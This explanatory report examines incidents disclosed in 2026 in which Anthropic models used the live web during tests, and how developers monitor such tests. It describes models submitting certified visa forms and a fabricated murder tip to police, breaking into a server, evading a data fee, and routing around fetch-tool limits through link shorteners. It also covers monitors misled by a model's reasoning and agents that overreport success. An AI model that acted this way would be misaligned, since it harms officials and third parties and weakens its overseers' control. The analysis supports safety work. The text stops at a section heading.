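# The Anthropic Test Model's Visa Applications and the Trump Task Force's Demand for AI Incident Reports

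## Background: testing AI agents on real websites, and US policy before October 2026

In May and August 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the applications in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that President Trump had announced on 4 October, responded by telling all AI companies in a statement that reporting and repairing such incidents is "not optional". The episode concerns both how developers test AI that can use a web browser and how much say the federal government has over those developers.

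### Agents and evaluations

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Other common tools are coding environments and email clients, according to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*.

The model takes in text and images and outputs only text, so it needs a second program, usually called a harness, to operate the browser. The harness sends the model its task along with a screenshot of the page, a text listing of the page's boxes and buttons, or both. The model outputs some reasoning and then an action in a set format, such as clicking a button, typing words into a box or scrolling down. The harness carries out the action in the browser and sends back the updated page, and the cycle repeats. A form several pages long can take dozens of rounds. The run ends when the model signals that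 it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or steps.

In this loop, the harness handles a click on "Submit", which sends the form, the same way it handles a click on "Next", unless someone has programmed it to stop and ask. In an automated test, there is usually nobody to ask. If a form requires information that the task didn't supply, the model can give up or make something up.

Developers test agents on web tasks because customers want agents to do this work, and because a model that can explain a form may still fail to complete one. Such a test is an evaluation, in which the developer gives a model tasks to measure its abilities or behaviour. Early scores were poor. According to the survey of earlier work in *WebForge* (2026), GPT-4 completed 14.41% of WebArena, a 2023 set of 812 tasks on four self-contained web applications, while people completed 78.24%. Today's agents are far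 better, but a tester who checks only whether an agent finished a task will miss any rules it broke along the way. The same survey describes ST-WebAgentBench, a variant that added safety rules to WebArena's tasks. The completion rate fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when only runs that obeyed the rules counted.

An agent's own report is weak evidence even of whether it completed the task. In *WebPageBench* (2026), agents claimed success far more often than they achieved it according to the websites' logs, and the size of the gap depended on the harness.

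### Closed copies and live internet access

Those logs existed because the websites were mock-ups that the testers controlled. Every action on a *WebPageBench* site writes an event to a database, and a task counts as done when the database contains the right list of events. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar benchmark with ten purpose-built sites and 1,800 tasks. A fixed seed generates the made-up users, catalogues and messages for each task, and the same action on the same page always leads to the same next page. A tester can therefore run two models under identical conditions, or rerun one model to find the step at which it went wrong. The tester can also reset the site after an agent makes a mistake.

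However, copied websites lack the network delays, half-loaded pages and server errors of real ones, any of which can derail an agent. *WAREX* (2025) criticizes benchmarks built on frozen snapshots for assuming that none of these failures happen. It proposes a partial fix, a program that sits between the agent and the website and injects such failures on purpose.

The alternative is live internet access, a test setup in which the model can reach real websites rather than only copies made for the test. This makes the test more realistic but harder to run. Web content changes, and *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks had expired within a year. Sites also use CAPTCHA puzzles and other defences against bots, which *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts will get stricter. Testers cannot inspect a real site's database to see what the agent's clicks changed, so they usually have a second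 AI model read the record of the run and judge whether the task succeeded. *WebForge* cites one study in which such a judge agreed with people only 68% of the time.

Besides burdening the tester, live access puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. A form that an agent wrongly submits on a real site goes to a clerk who may have no way to tell it from a genuine one, whereas on a closed copy it only enters the tester's own database. Much of this danger comes from acting on the web rather than reading it. *StressWeb* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that require clicking, typing and multi-step workflows from those that only require browsing. In practice, this distinction is hard to enforce because a browser submits forms over the same connection it uses to fetch pages.

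Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security tests in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models had access to the live internet. In some tests a misconfiguration had left the internet open to the models, while in another the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model access. The institute's tests covered 122 challenges, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as KRDO reported.

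Anthropic also deliberately gave its models live web access in some internal evaluations to grade Claude on real-world tasks. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes this practice and reports that in October the company switched off live access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools work reliably.

### Transcripts

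A transcript is the stored record of what a model wrote and did during a run. An agent's transcript alternates between reasoning and actions, often with no human turn in between. It can be very long. In the security tests that Anthropic analysed in an assessment of 9 September, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

So there is normally a record of what an agent did from the moment it happens. But the usual output of an evaluation is a score, and a grading program can produce it without anyone reading the transcript.

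The September assessment shows how long a serious problem can go unnoticed in transcripts. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a batch, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The batch included a case from January in which a model had broken into outside systems. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, a task that would take a person more than 17 years at one transcript a minute, day and night.

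Besides the volume, reviewers can miss incidents that differ from the kind they are searching for. A search for hacking, for example, will miss a false entry on a government form, because no hacking is involved. According to Rijo, Anthropic's review began in July with security tests and then moved on to other runs with internet access. In those runs, Anthropic first looked for cases as severe as the break-ins. It found none, and then looked for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in ways that nobody intended.

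Automated monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the old security cases. They would have missed the worst case because the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor as well. Models also do not write down everything that affects their actions, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful human reader of a transcript has an incomplete account of why a model acted.

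Network logs are a second kind of record, and they do not depend on what the model writes. They show which outside addresses a test machine contacted. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the summer's incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the House of Representatives asked whether anyone had collected such logs and whose job it was to review them. The office also asked again whether anyone had noticed odd traffic before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed.

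### The June executive order and the export controls

Federal AI policy in mid-2026 mostly concerned the weeks before a model's release. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

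The order told federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early outside users whom the government would help select. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes these steps, and *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework. The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

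The White House kept all this voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, saying this would be "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. The legal commentary in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests, however, that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, since a developer that stays out risks harm to its reputation and national security scrutiny.

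The framework deals with a model's capabilities, which are a separate problem from what the model does to other people's websites while its developer is still testing it. One provision does mention agents. According to Rubin and colleagues, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, or who uses agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. That provision is aimed at criminals who use AI as a tool, and applying it to a developer whose test went wrong would be hard to justify.

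On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them anywhere abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and that the administration sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

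That dispute is over, and both models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Lawfare also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure that summer, though it had received a letter backed by penalties rather than a request. The episode is relevant to interpreting later White House demands because a framework could be voluntary on paper while the government still had other powers to compel companies.

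### Anthropic and the administration

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had deteriorated months before the June letter. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Talks over how the military could use Claude then stalled. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

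On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military contracts. Anthropic responded the same day in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), promising to go to court and objecting that the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, and on 5 March the company confirmed that the designation was official.

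Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds, and so far it has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes that ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in Claude (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

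Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

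The August ruling is the best evidence for the suspicion that the government singles Anthropic out, but it concerns the Pentagon's conduct in one contract dispute. Anthropic still dealt with other parts of the government. It had an arrangement with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. In September the leaders of AI companies signed a pledge with Trump. In the autumn Anthropic found that its models had misused government websites during tests. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, as it reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

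On 26 October Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public, and among the risks it listed were "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". This risk concerned employees' own visas, and Anthropic linked it to its public positions on AI regulation and safety. Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, counts 219 people whom the government approved for H-1B skilled-worker visas with the company between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the government had taken any such action. The administration had, however, already suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labour certification programme through which many foreign workers seek green cards.

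## The visa applications submitted by an Anthropic test model

The main source for the visa applications is an unnamed State Department official, whose account appears in Axios's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). According to the official, Anthropic told the department on Thursday 8 October that one of its testing models had submitted one nonimmigrant visa application in May and 19 in August. (A nonimmigrant visa is for a temporary stay, such as a holiday or a degree course.) The model had used the publicly accessible form on the department's website. The official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

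Later articles repeat these numbers without an independent count. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, summarises the Axios story, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the same figures of 19 and one in December. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes the core of the story to a State Department spokesman, so it has more support than one anonymous remark.

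Anthropic's report of 9 October has a category for Claude submitting "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", but it does not name the federal agencies involved. Anthropic says it left out names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations asked it to. The public knows about the State Department's part because the government disclosed it.

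### The timeline

Nobody has published the exact days in May and August, so some of the intervals below are ranges.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model submits one application | May | | State Department official, in Curi and colleagues |
| The model submits 19 more | August | Two to four months | The same official |
| Anthropic discovers the incidents | Late September | Three weeks to two months | Task force statement, in Curi and colleagues |
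| Anthropic tells the State Department | 8 October | One to two and a half weeks | State Department official |
| Anthropic tells the task force and publishes its report | 9 October | One day | Task force statement and Anthropic |

The State Department learned of the May application 130 to 160 days after the model sent it, and of the August ones 38 to 68 days after. For most of that time, Anthropic did not know about them either. There is no sign that the department noticed anything unusual before Anthropic contacted it.

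The accounts differ slightly on when Anthropic made the discovery. The task force puts it in late September. In *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times article of 9 October, 杨 (2026) writes that Anthropic found the problems while reviewing its models' records from July. The Times was probably referring to the start of Anthropic's transcript review, which was in July. A discovery that month could not have covered the 19 of 20 visa applications that the model sent in August.

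### Where the story of the broken practice form comes from

The usual explanation is that the model was working on a practice copy of a government form and the copy stopped working. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the mock page failed to load or the model closed it, and that the model then went to the live State Department site and submitted "20 incomplete applications". Cross does not cite a source for this.

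杨's summary from a day earlier gives the same explanation and attributes it to Anthropic. An unreleased research model was assigned to fill in a mock government form. The mock form did not load, or the model closed it by mistake, and the model went to the website with the official form and submitted that form instead. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to tell the Times anything beyond what was in the company's blog post, so the explanation very likely comes from the post.

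However, 杨 never mentions visas. The explanation follows a passage about a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police through an online form, so a reader could take it as an account of the tip. Cross's article appears to be the first to apply the explanation to the visa applications. It fits them well because the State Department official also described a model under test and a real government form. But Anthropic did not name the department, and the official did not mention a practice page. The broken practice form is the best explanation available, but neither side has publicly confirmed it.

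According to 杨, a model submitted a form to a government agency despite explicit orders not to. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) calls it a federal form. It is also unclear whether this was the visa form. If it was, the model disobeyed a direct instruction as well as straying from its task. Otherwise, there is no evidence that anyone had told the model not to apply for visas.

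The word "incomplete" seems to come from Cross alone. The State Department official, as Axios reported the remarks, spoke simply of applications.

The model's name is not public either. The official called it a testing model, and 杨's summary describes it as a "non-frontier" research model, meaning one less capable than the company's most advanced models. That rules out the flagship models that the administration had restricted in June. It also means that less capable models can cause incidents of this kind.

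### How an online visa application works

Applicants for most temporary visas use Form DS-160, which is on the State Department's website. The official did not give a form number, but the description fits the DS-160. Applicants don't need an account. They choose an embassy or consulate, copy a code from a picture as a check against bots, and answer many pages of questions about their passport, travel plans, family, work, education, social media accounts, and any criminal record or links to terrorism.

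On the last page, the applicant clicks a button to sign and submit the form. The click is an electronic signature, by which the applicant certifies under penalty of perjury that they have read and understood the questions and that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. With few exceptions, applicants must sign for themselves even if someone else, such as a travel agent, filled in the form. After submission, the website shows a confirmation page with a barcode.

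After submitting the form, the applicant pays a fee, which the department set in 2023 at $185 for tourists and students, and books an interview. At the embassy or consulate, staff take fingerprints and use the barcode to call up the form. A consular officer examines the passport, questions the applicant and then issues or refuses the visa. Some applicants can skip the interview, but they must still pay and hand over a passport. Under federal regulations, an application counts as made only when the signed form goes to a consular officer for a decision, along with the fee and any required documents.

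It is unsurprising that the department processed none of the 20 forms, because a form stays in the database until someone pays the fee and turns up with a passport, whether or not anybody suspects that it is false. Without an applicant, the forms could have stayed there indefinitely. Nothing in the procedure supports the idea that they were discovered just in time, which EconoTimes might suggest when it writes that the department had processed none of them "when discovered".

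The model could not have obtained a visa this way or slowed the department down much. The department issued more than ten million nonimmigrant visas in the 2023 fiscal year, and a form submitted without payment doesn't take up an interview slot.

The plausible harm was to individuals. The form requires a name and a passport number, and consular officers can compare a new application with earlier ones. If the model entered a real person's details, that person might one day have to explain an application they never made. The details the model entered are not public. A tester would normally supply an invented applicant for a practice form, which would make this harm unlikely, but an invented passport number can still match a real one by chance.

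The word "incomplete" is also puzzling, because the DS-160 website rejects submissions with blank mandatory fields. If the model submitted the forms, as the official said, it must have put something in every mandatory field. Cross may have meant that nobody paid the fee or attended an interview, or may have used the word loosely. In any case, the word should not reassure anyone, since a completed form with made-up answers is a false certification, unlike a half-empty draft.

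### What could have stopped the run

If the practice-form explanation is right, the visa applications resulted from a series of ordinary faults, and fixing any one of several things would have prevented them.

The task's wording may have been too loose. Press coverage does not quote it, so it is unclear how firmly it tied the model to the practice page. If the model was told only to "fill in the visa application form", it had a reason to look for the form elsewhere once the practice page was gone. "Fill in the form at this address, and stop if it does not load" would probably have helped. But if the visa form was the one the model had been ordered not to submit, the model had already broken a written rule. Because a model may not follow its instructions, a test that can reach real government websites also needs other safeguards.

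The broken page was an ordinary software fault that a short script could have caught. Before each run, the script would open the practice page, check for the expected boxes and cancel the run if they were missing. Cancelling would be no loss, because a run without a working form can't measure how well a model fills one in. A check at the start would not catch a page that fails halfway through or that the model closes, so the harness also has to check during the run that the practice form is still open.

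Testers can also find out in advance what a model does when a page fails by causing failures on purpose, as *WAREX* does. If Anthropic had tested the model this way on a closed network, it might have seen the model look for a substitute without involving any real website.

The hardest part to explain is why the model chose the real form as a substitute. Cross attributes the choice to persistence, since developers want agents that find a workaround when something blocks them. This is plausible, but the model may instead have mistaken the real form for the practice one, particularly if it had been told to expect a practice form and the two looked alike. Something similar had happened before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the models in the misconfigured security tests had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet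 access.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the model knew that the site was real and continued in order to finish the task, training it to stop and report a missing page should help. If it believed that the real site was the practice site, it would have seen nothing to report, and the testers would have needed to mark the practice pages in a way that no real website could match. The transcripts could help settle this, because they should include whatever the model wrote just before it opened the State Department's site. A remark such as "the practice form is down, so I will use the official one" would be strong evidence of persistence.

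Knowing the number of runs would also help. Testers commonly run the same task many times to get a stable score, so a single broken page in August could have led to all 19 applications. One long run might also have submitted the form repeatedly. Rijo notes that Anthropic's report does not give the share of runs in which its models behaved in these ways. If the practice page failed in 20 runs and the model turned to the real form in 19 of them, this was close to its standard response, but if the page failed in 20,000 runs, it was a rare lapse. The test setup would need much the same fix in both cases.

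Whatever its reasoning, the model could submit a real form only because its browser could reach the real website. A practice form needs only one site, so the testers could have allowed the browser to reach only that site, which would have blocked the State Department's page. This is the most dependable of the fixes because it does not require the model to understand or obey anything, and it works even when the practice page breaks.

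It is not publicly known whether the testers deliberately switched on live internet access for this task, as Anthropic did for some others. If they did, the design was odd, because the practice copy was presumably meant to keep the model away from the real form and could do so only while it worked.

A pause before submission would have been a second barrier. In its safety guidance for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension for customers, Anthropic recommends that users review the model's proposed actions before approving them, "especially on new websites". Nobody can approve every click in thousands of automated runs, but the harness could allow clicks on the practice site and block or hold any submission to another address. Such submissions should almost never occur in a test like this.

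The same guidance prohibits Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs. The DS-160 website has long had one on its first page. If the form was the DS-160 and the CAPTCHA was still in place, the model got past it 20 times, and neither Anthropic nor the State Department has explained how. Research models may not have the same restrictions as products, which could explain any departure from the guidance.

Nothing alerted Anthropic after the May application. An alert then would not have undone that submission, but it could have prevented the 19 in August. A simple alert could have gone off whenever a test machine contacted a government address that was not part of its task. Another could have compared the agent's reports with the practice site's database. If an agent reports that it has submitted a form but the database has no new entry, the agent is either wrong or has submitted something somewhere else.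 A grading program would normally only mark such a run as failed, and failed runs are too common in testing to draw attention.

The August applications are harder to excuse than the May one. By then Anthropic was reviewing transcripts, and on 30 July it had reported that its models had reached real computer systems during security tests. But the review covered past runs and prioritized security tests, so a form-filling evaluation ranked low and kept its live access.

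Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had scanned 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to security. The scan did not reveal the visa applications, and according to Anthropic it found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins the company already knew of. That finding could be correct even if the scan included the visa runs, because submitting a false form is less serious than a break-in. Anthropic found the applications only later in September, after it had begun to look for less serious cases. The company says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in its October report.

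### "On their own", "rogue", "breach" and "fraudulent"

Descriptions of the event vary widely in how much they blame the model, the company or nobody. The New York Times wrote that Anthropic's agents were "acting on their own", in a sentence quoted by Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The phrase is accurate in that no person told the model to apply for visas, but misleading if it suggests that the model started the activity itself. Anthropic had started the run, given the model a form-filling task and supplied the browser. The model improvised one step that this setup had left open to it.

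Gold uses the stronger word "rogue" for the behaviour that the task force wants companies to report, and 杨's headline uses a Chinese term meaning "out of control". In ordinary use, a rogue agent defies the people in charge of it. Whether this model did so depends on whether it was told not to submit the visa form, which is unresolved. If it was, it defied its operators, though apparently to finish the task they had given it. If it wasn't, "rogue" is too strong for a model that filled in the wrong copy of the form. In either case, there is no evidence that the model wanted visas or had a plan of its own.

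"Breach" is the wrong word for the visa applications. It appears in the Axios headline, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) uses similar language. To breach a system is to get past a control that keeps people out, and the visa form was open to the public. The State Department official said that nobody had hacked the department. The model may have got past the picture code, which controls who may use the form, but solving it does not give access to anyone's data. Both headlines cover several incidents, and some of the others did involve models getting around access controls. But a reader who sees "breach" next to "visa applications" will reasonably think that an AI broke into the visa system.

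The task force also described the incidents collectively as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". This is partly right for the visa applications. Although anyone may open the form, only a real applicant may sign it, and the model certified answers on behalf of somebody who had not applied. The certifications were false, and the department had not agreed to receive test data. But fraud usually means deceiving someone on purpose to gain something. Nobody has reported that Anthropic knew about the submissions at the time, and the company had nothing to gain from visas for people who would never travel. Whether the submissions meet the legal definition of fraud is a separate question, which depends on what the law requires people to have known or intended.

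Anthropic describes the incidents more mildly, calling the actions "unintended" and saying that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Both statements are consistent with what the State Department official said about the visas. But "unintended" describes the company's state of mind and leaves out that it had let a test model reach real government forms. The impact was small largely because a visa application can't lead to anything without a fee and usually an interview, which the State Department requires for its own reasons. A model can send a false report to the police without meeting either requirement.

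## The false homicide tip and the other actions Anthropic disclosed

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that customers had been using since Anthropic released it the previous October. It filled in the tip form on the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com as though it had been a witness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

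The model had seen nobody, and its message seems to contain only information already on the page. A detective might have taken it for a second sighting that confirmed the first, and following it up would have meant looking for a witness who did not exist.

### An invented task on a real page

Anthropic wrote in its report, as quoted by ABC News, that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". In an exercise like this, the model receives a page, comes up with a task a visitor might do there, and carries it out. A developer can get thousands of varied web tasks this way without anyone having to write them. The obvious task is to look for a product on a shop's page, or to send a tip on a page with a tip form. Because the model had no information about the murder, it could only complete the tip form by making something up.

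The best available explanation for the visa applications is that a practice form broke and the model looked for another. In Philadelphia, the exercise assigned the real page, and no malfunction has been reported. A script that checks whether the practice page has loaded would not have helped there, because there was no practice page.

According to ABC News, Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data or making "destructive" submissions, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general. So the homicide tip cannot be the form that, in 杨's summary, a model submitted to a government agency despite explicit orders not to.

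Whoever wrote those rules seems to have been thinking about accounts, money and stored data. The rules don't prohibit lying, unless "destructive" covers it, and a model could easily take that word to mean deleting things. A list of prohibitions also suits randomly chosen pages badly, because it permits anything its author didn't think of, and nobody can foresee what a random page will offer. A list of permitted actions, such as reading, searching and sorting results, would have excluded the tip form even if nobody had thought of the police. It would also have narrowed the range of tasks, though testers could still practise forms on copies.

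The gap in the instructions explains why the model broke no explicit rule (or at most a vague one), but not why it treated a false murder tip as an acceptable example task. Few people would have done so with the same instructions. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів* (Syzov, 2026) reports the company's view that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

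The false tip is consistent with either of two tendencies that Anthropic named in its September assessment of the break-ins. One is "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregards or misreads evidence that it is on the real internet. The model may have thought the whole exercise was pretend, since "example tasks" sounds like practice. The other is "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The model may have known the form was real and given no weight to the people who would read it.

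### What became of the tip

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. According to ABC News, officials did not explain why, and the police have not disclosed which murder it concerned. The filter may have reacted to the wording or to some technical sign of an automated visitor. The reason matters for judging how close the case came to doing harm. If the filter detected an automated browser, it would probably catch the next agent too, but if it reacted to vague wording, a more detailed false tip would get through. Making the filter stricter could also block real tips, because real witnesses can be vague.

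*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic representatives after learning of the tip. The department then made the case public itself on Friday 9 October. Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, said Anthropic planned to publish its report that day. Anthropic named no public body in the report except the police department, which it named only in a note at the end mentioning that the department had disclosed the case.

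### Three delays

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and said the city must not be left unaware when such incidents affect its systems. The delay in detecting the tip and the delay in reporting it had different causes, and there was a third delay before the public heard of the case. The dates of detection and notice come from the police statement.

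| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From event to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| From detection to notice | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| From notice to publication | 7 October to 9 October | 2 days |

The police therefore waited 81 days, longer than the two months they complained about. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of those days.

Anthropic says the first interval was long because it searched for severe cases before milder ones. That order is reasonable for a company that has just learned that its models broke into other people's systems. Anthropic also had worse delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the January break-in went undiscovered until August, a gap of at least six months.

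But the account explains only why the search was slow. The model sent the tip in July, the same month the review started. An alert triggered when a test machine submitted a form to a police department could have brought the tip to someone's attention by Monday morning. Anthropic found it by searching past records because it had nothing that reliably caught such actions as they happened.

The order of the search does not explain the nine days after 28 September. Anthropic would have spent some of that time reading the transcript, confirming that the form had gone through and finding the right person to call. It was also dealing with other agencies. It told the police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and the White House task force on 9 October, the day the report came out. The close dates suggest that the company prepared the notices together with the report instead of sending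 each one as soon as it had confirmed a case, though it may also have confirmed several cases at once. On 29 September, during those nine days, Amodei was at the White House for Trump's meeting with AI company leaders. Whether he had heard about the tip by then is not public.

The case for waiting to notify an agency is weak when the incident is a false tip, because police may be working on the tip until they learn it is false, and they can discard it within minutes once they do. Anthropic could not have known that this tip was in a spam folder until it asked. There is more reason to wait with other kinds of incidents, since a hasty notice can be wrong and an agency may prefer one complete account to several partial ones.

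The two days between notice and publication are harder to judge because a short interval is not always good. Publishing quickly does no damage when the problem is a false tip that the police can delete. But if a model has found a flaw in an organisation's software, the organisation needs time to repair it before other people learn where to look. Anthropic dealt with this by leaving out the organisations' names and much of the detail, which let it publish early but made its account difficult to check.

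### The other cases

Anthropic sorts the actions in the report into four categories, one of which is submitting sensitive forms. The other three mostly concern models that ran into an obstacle while looking for something. According to Syzov, the agents had been told to solve problems by finding resources on the internet.

In one category, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which Rijo identifies as a university's. This category best fits words such as "hacking" and "breach", since running commands on another organisation's machine without permission is a break-in, however basic the flaw. Anthropic nevertheless ranks it, along with the rest, as significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

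Another category covers data behind a token or a fee. A token is a string of characters that a website accepts as proof of permission. In one case, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The direct loss from one such query is the fee. The case is more interesting as evidence about the model, which found a way to avoid the fee despite a clear sign that the agency charged for the data.

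The last category involves services that turn a long web address into a short one that redirects to it. Claude used them to get around limits in its fetch tool, the program it uses to retrieve web pages. Rijo notes that the report names one of these services, da.gd, whose operator had contacted Anthropic. This probably caused almost no harm to outsiders, and the limits were Anthropic's own, unlike the fee and the token, which belonged to someone else. But a developer relies on such limits to keep a test contained, and a model that gets around them to fetch a page might get around them for other reasons too. It therefore seems wrong to rank this case last, as a ranking based only on effects on outsiders would.

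Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". Accounts from the police and the State Department support this for the tip and the visa applications, but no affected organisation has publicly given such an account for the server or the paid database. Rijo points out that nobody independent has verified the cases or their consequences, and that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Without the number of incidents, readers can't work out the total impact, even if each incident had little.

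The arrangements for the earlier break-ins were stricter. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, the independent evaluation group, wide access to transcripts and permission to hear confidential information from employees. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended.

### What the search could have missed

According to the October report, Anthropic was still scanning a much larger pool of transcripts that it considers lower-risk, its own staff's use of Claude, and the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.) The company plans to report new cases as it finds them, according to Rijo.

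False forms are hard to find in such a pool because a run that produces one can look like a success. In Philadelphia, the model came up with a task, filled in the form and submitted it without encountering an error message, password or locked page. The only problem was that the contents were untrue and the recipient was real. A human or model reviewer has to check who would receive the form and whether they would want it.

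Searching by severity also required Anthropic to decide in advance what a severe case looks like. But the severity of a case like the false tip depends on what other people do after the model submits the form, which is where the transcript ends. If a homicide detective had acted on the tip, the case would have been serious, but the transcript would have been identical.

The report also leaves out customers' agents. It covers evaluations and internal use, but Haiku 4.5 was on sale, and a customer could give it a browser and equally loose instructions. Anthropic's findings are therefore a poor guide to how often its models submit false forms overall.

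A developer can measure how much a search misses by planting transcripts with known violations and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 80 of 100 planted cases and 40 real ones, it has probably missed about ten more real ones, provided the planted cases resemble them. Anthropic said its new tooling blocked every case it described, but this is a weaker test. The company had already found those cases, so they are likely to be easier to recognise, and the developers may have designed the tooling with them in mind. The result also doesn't show how often the tooling blocks harmless actions, and a tool that blocked everything would score just as well.

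### Switching off the live web

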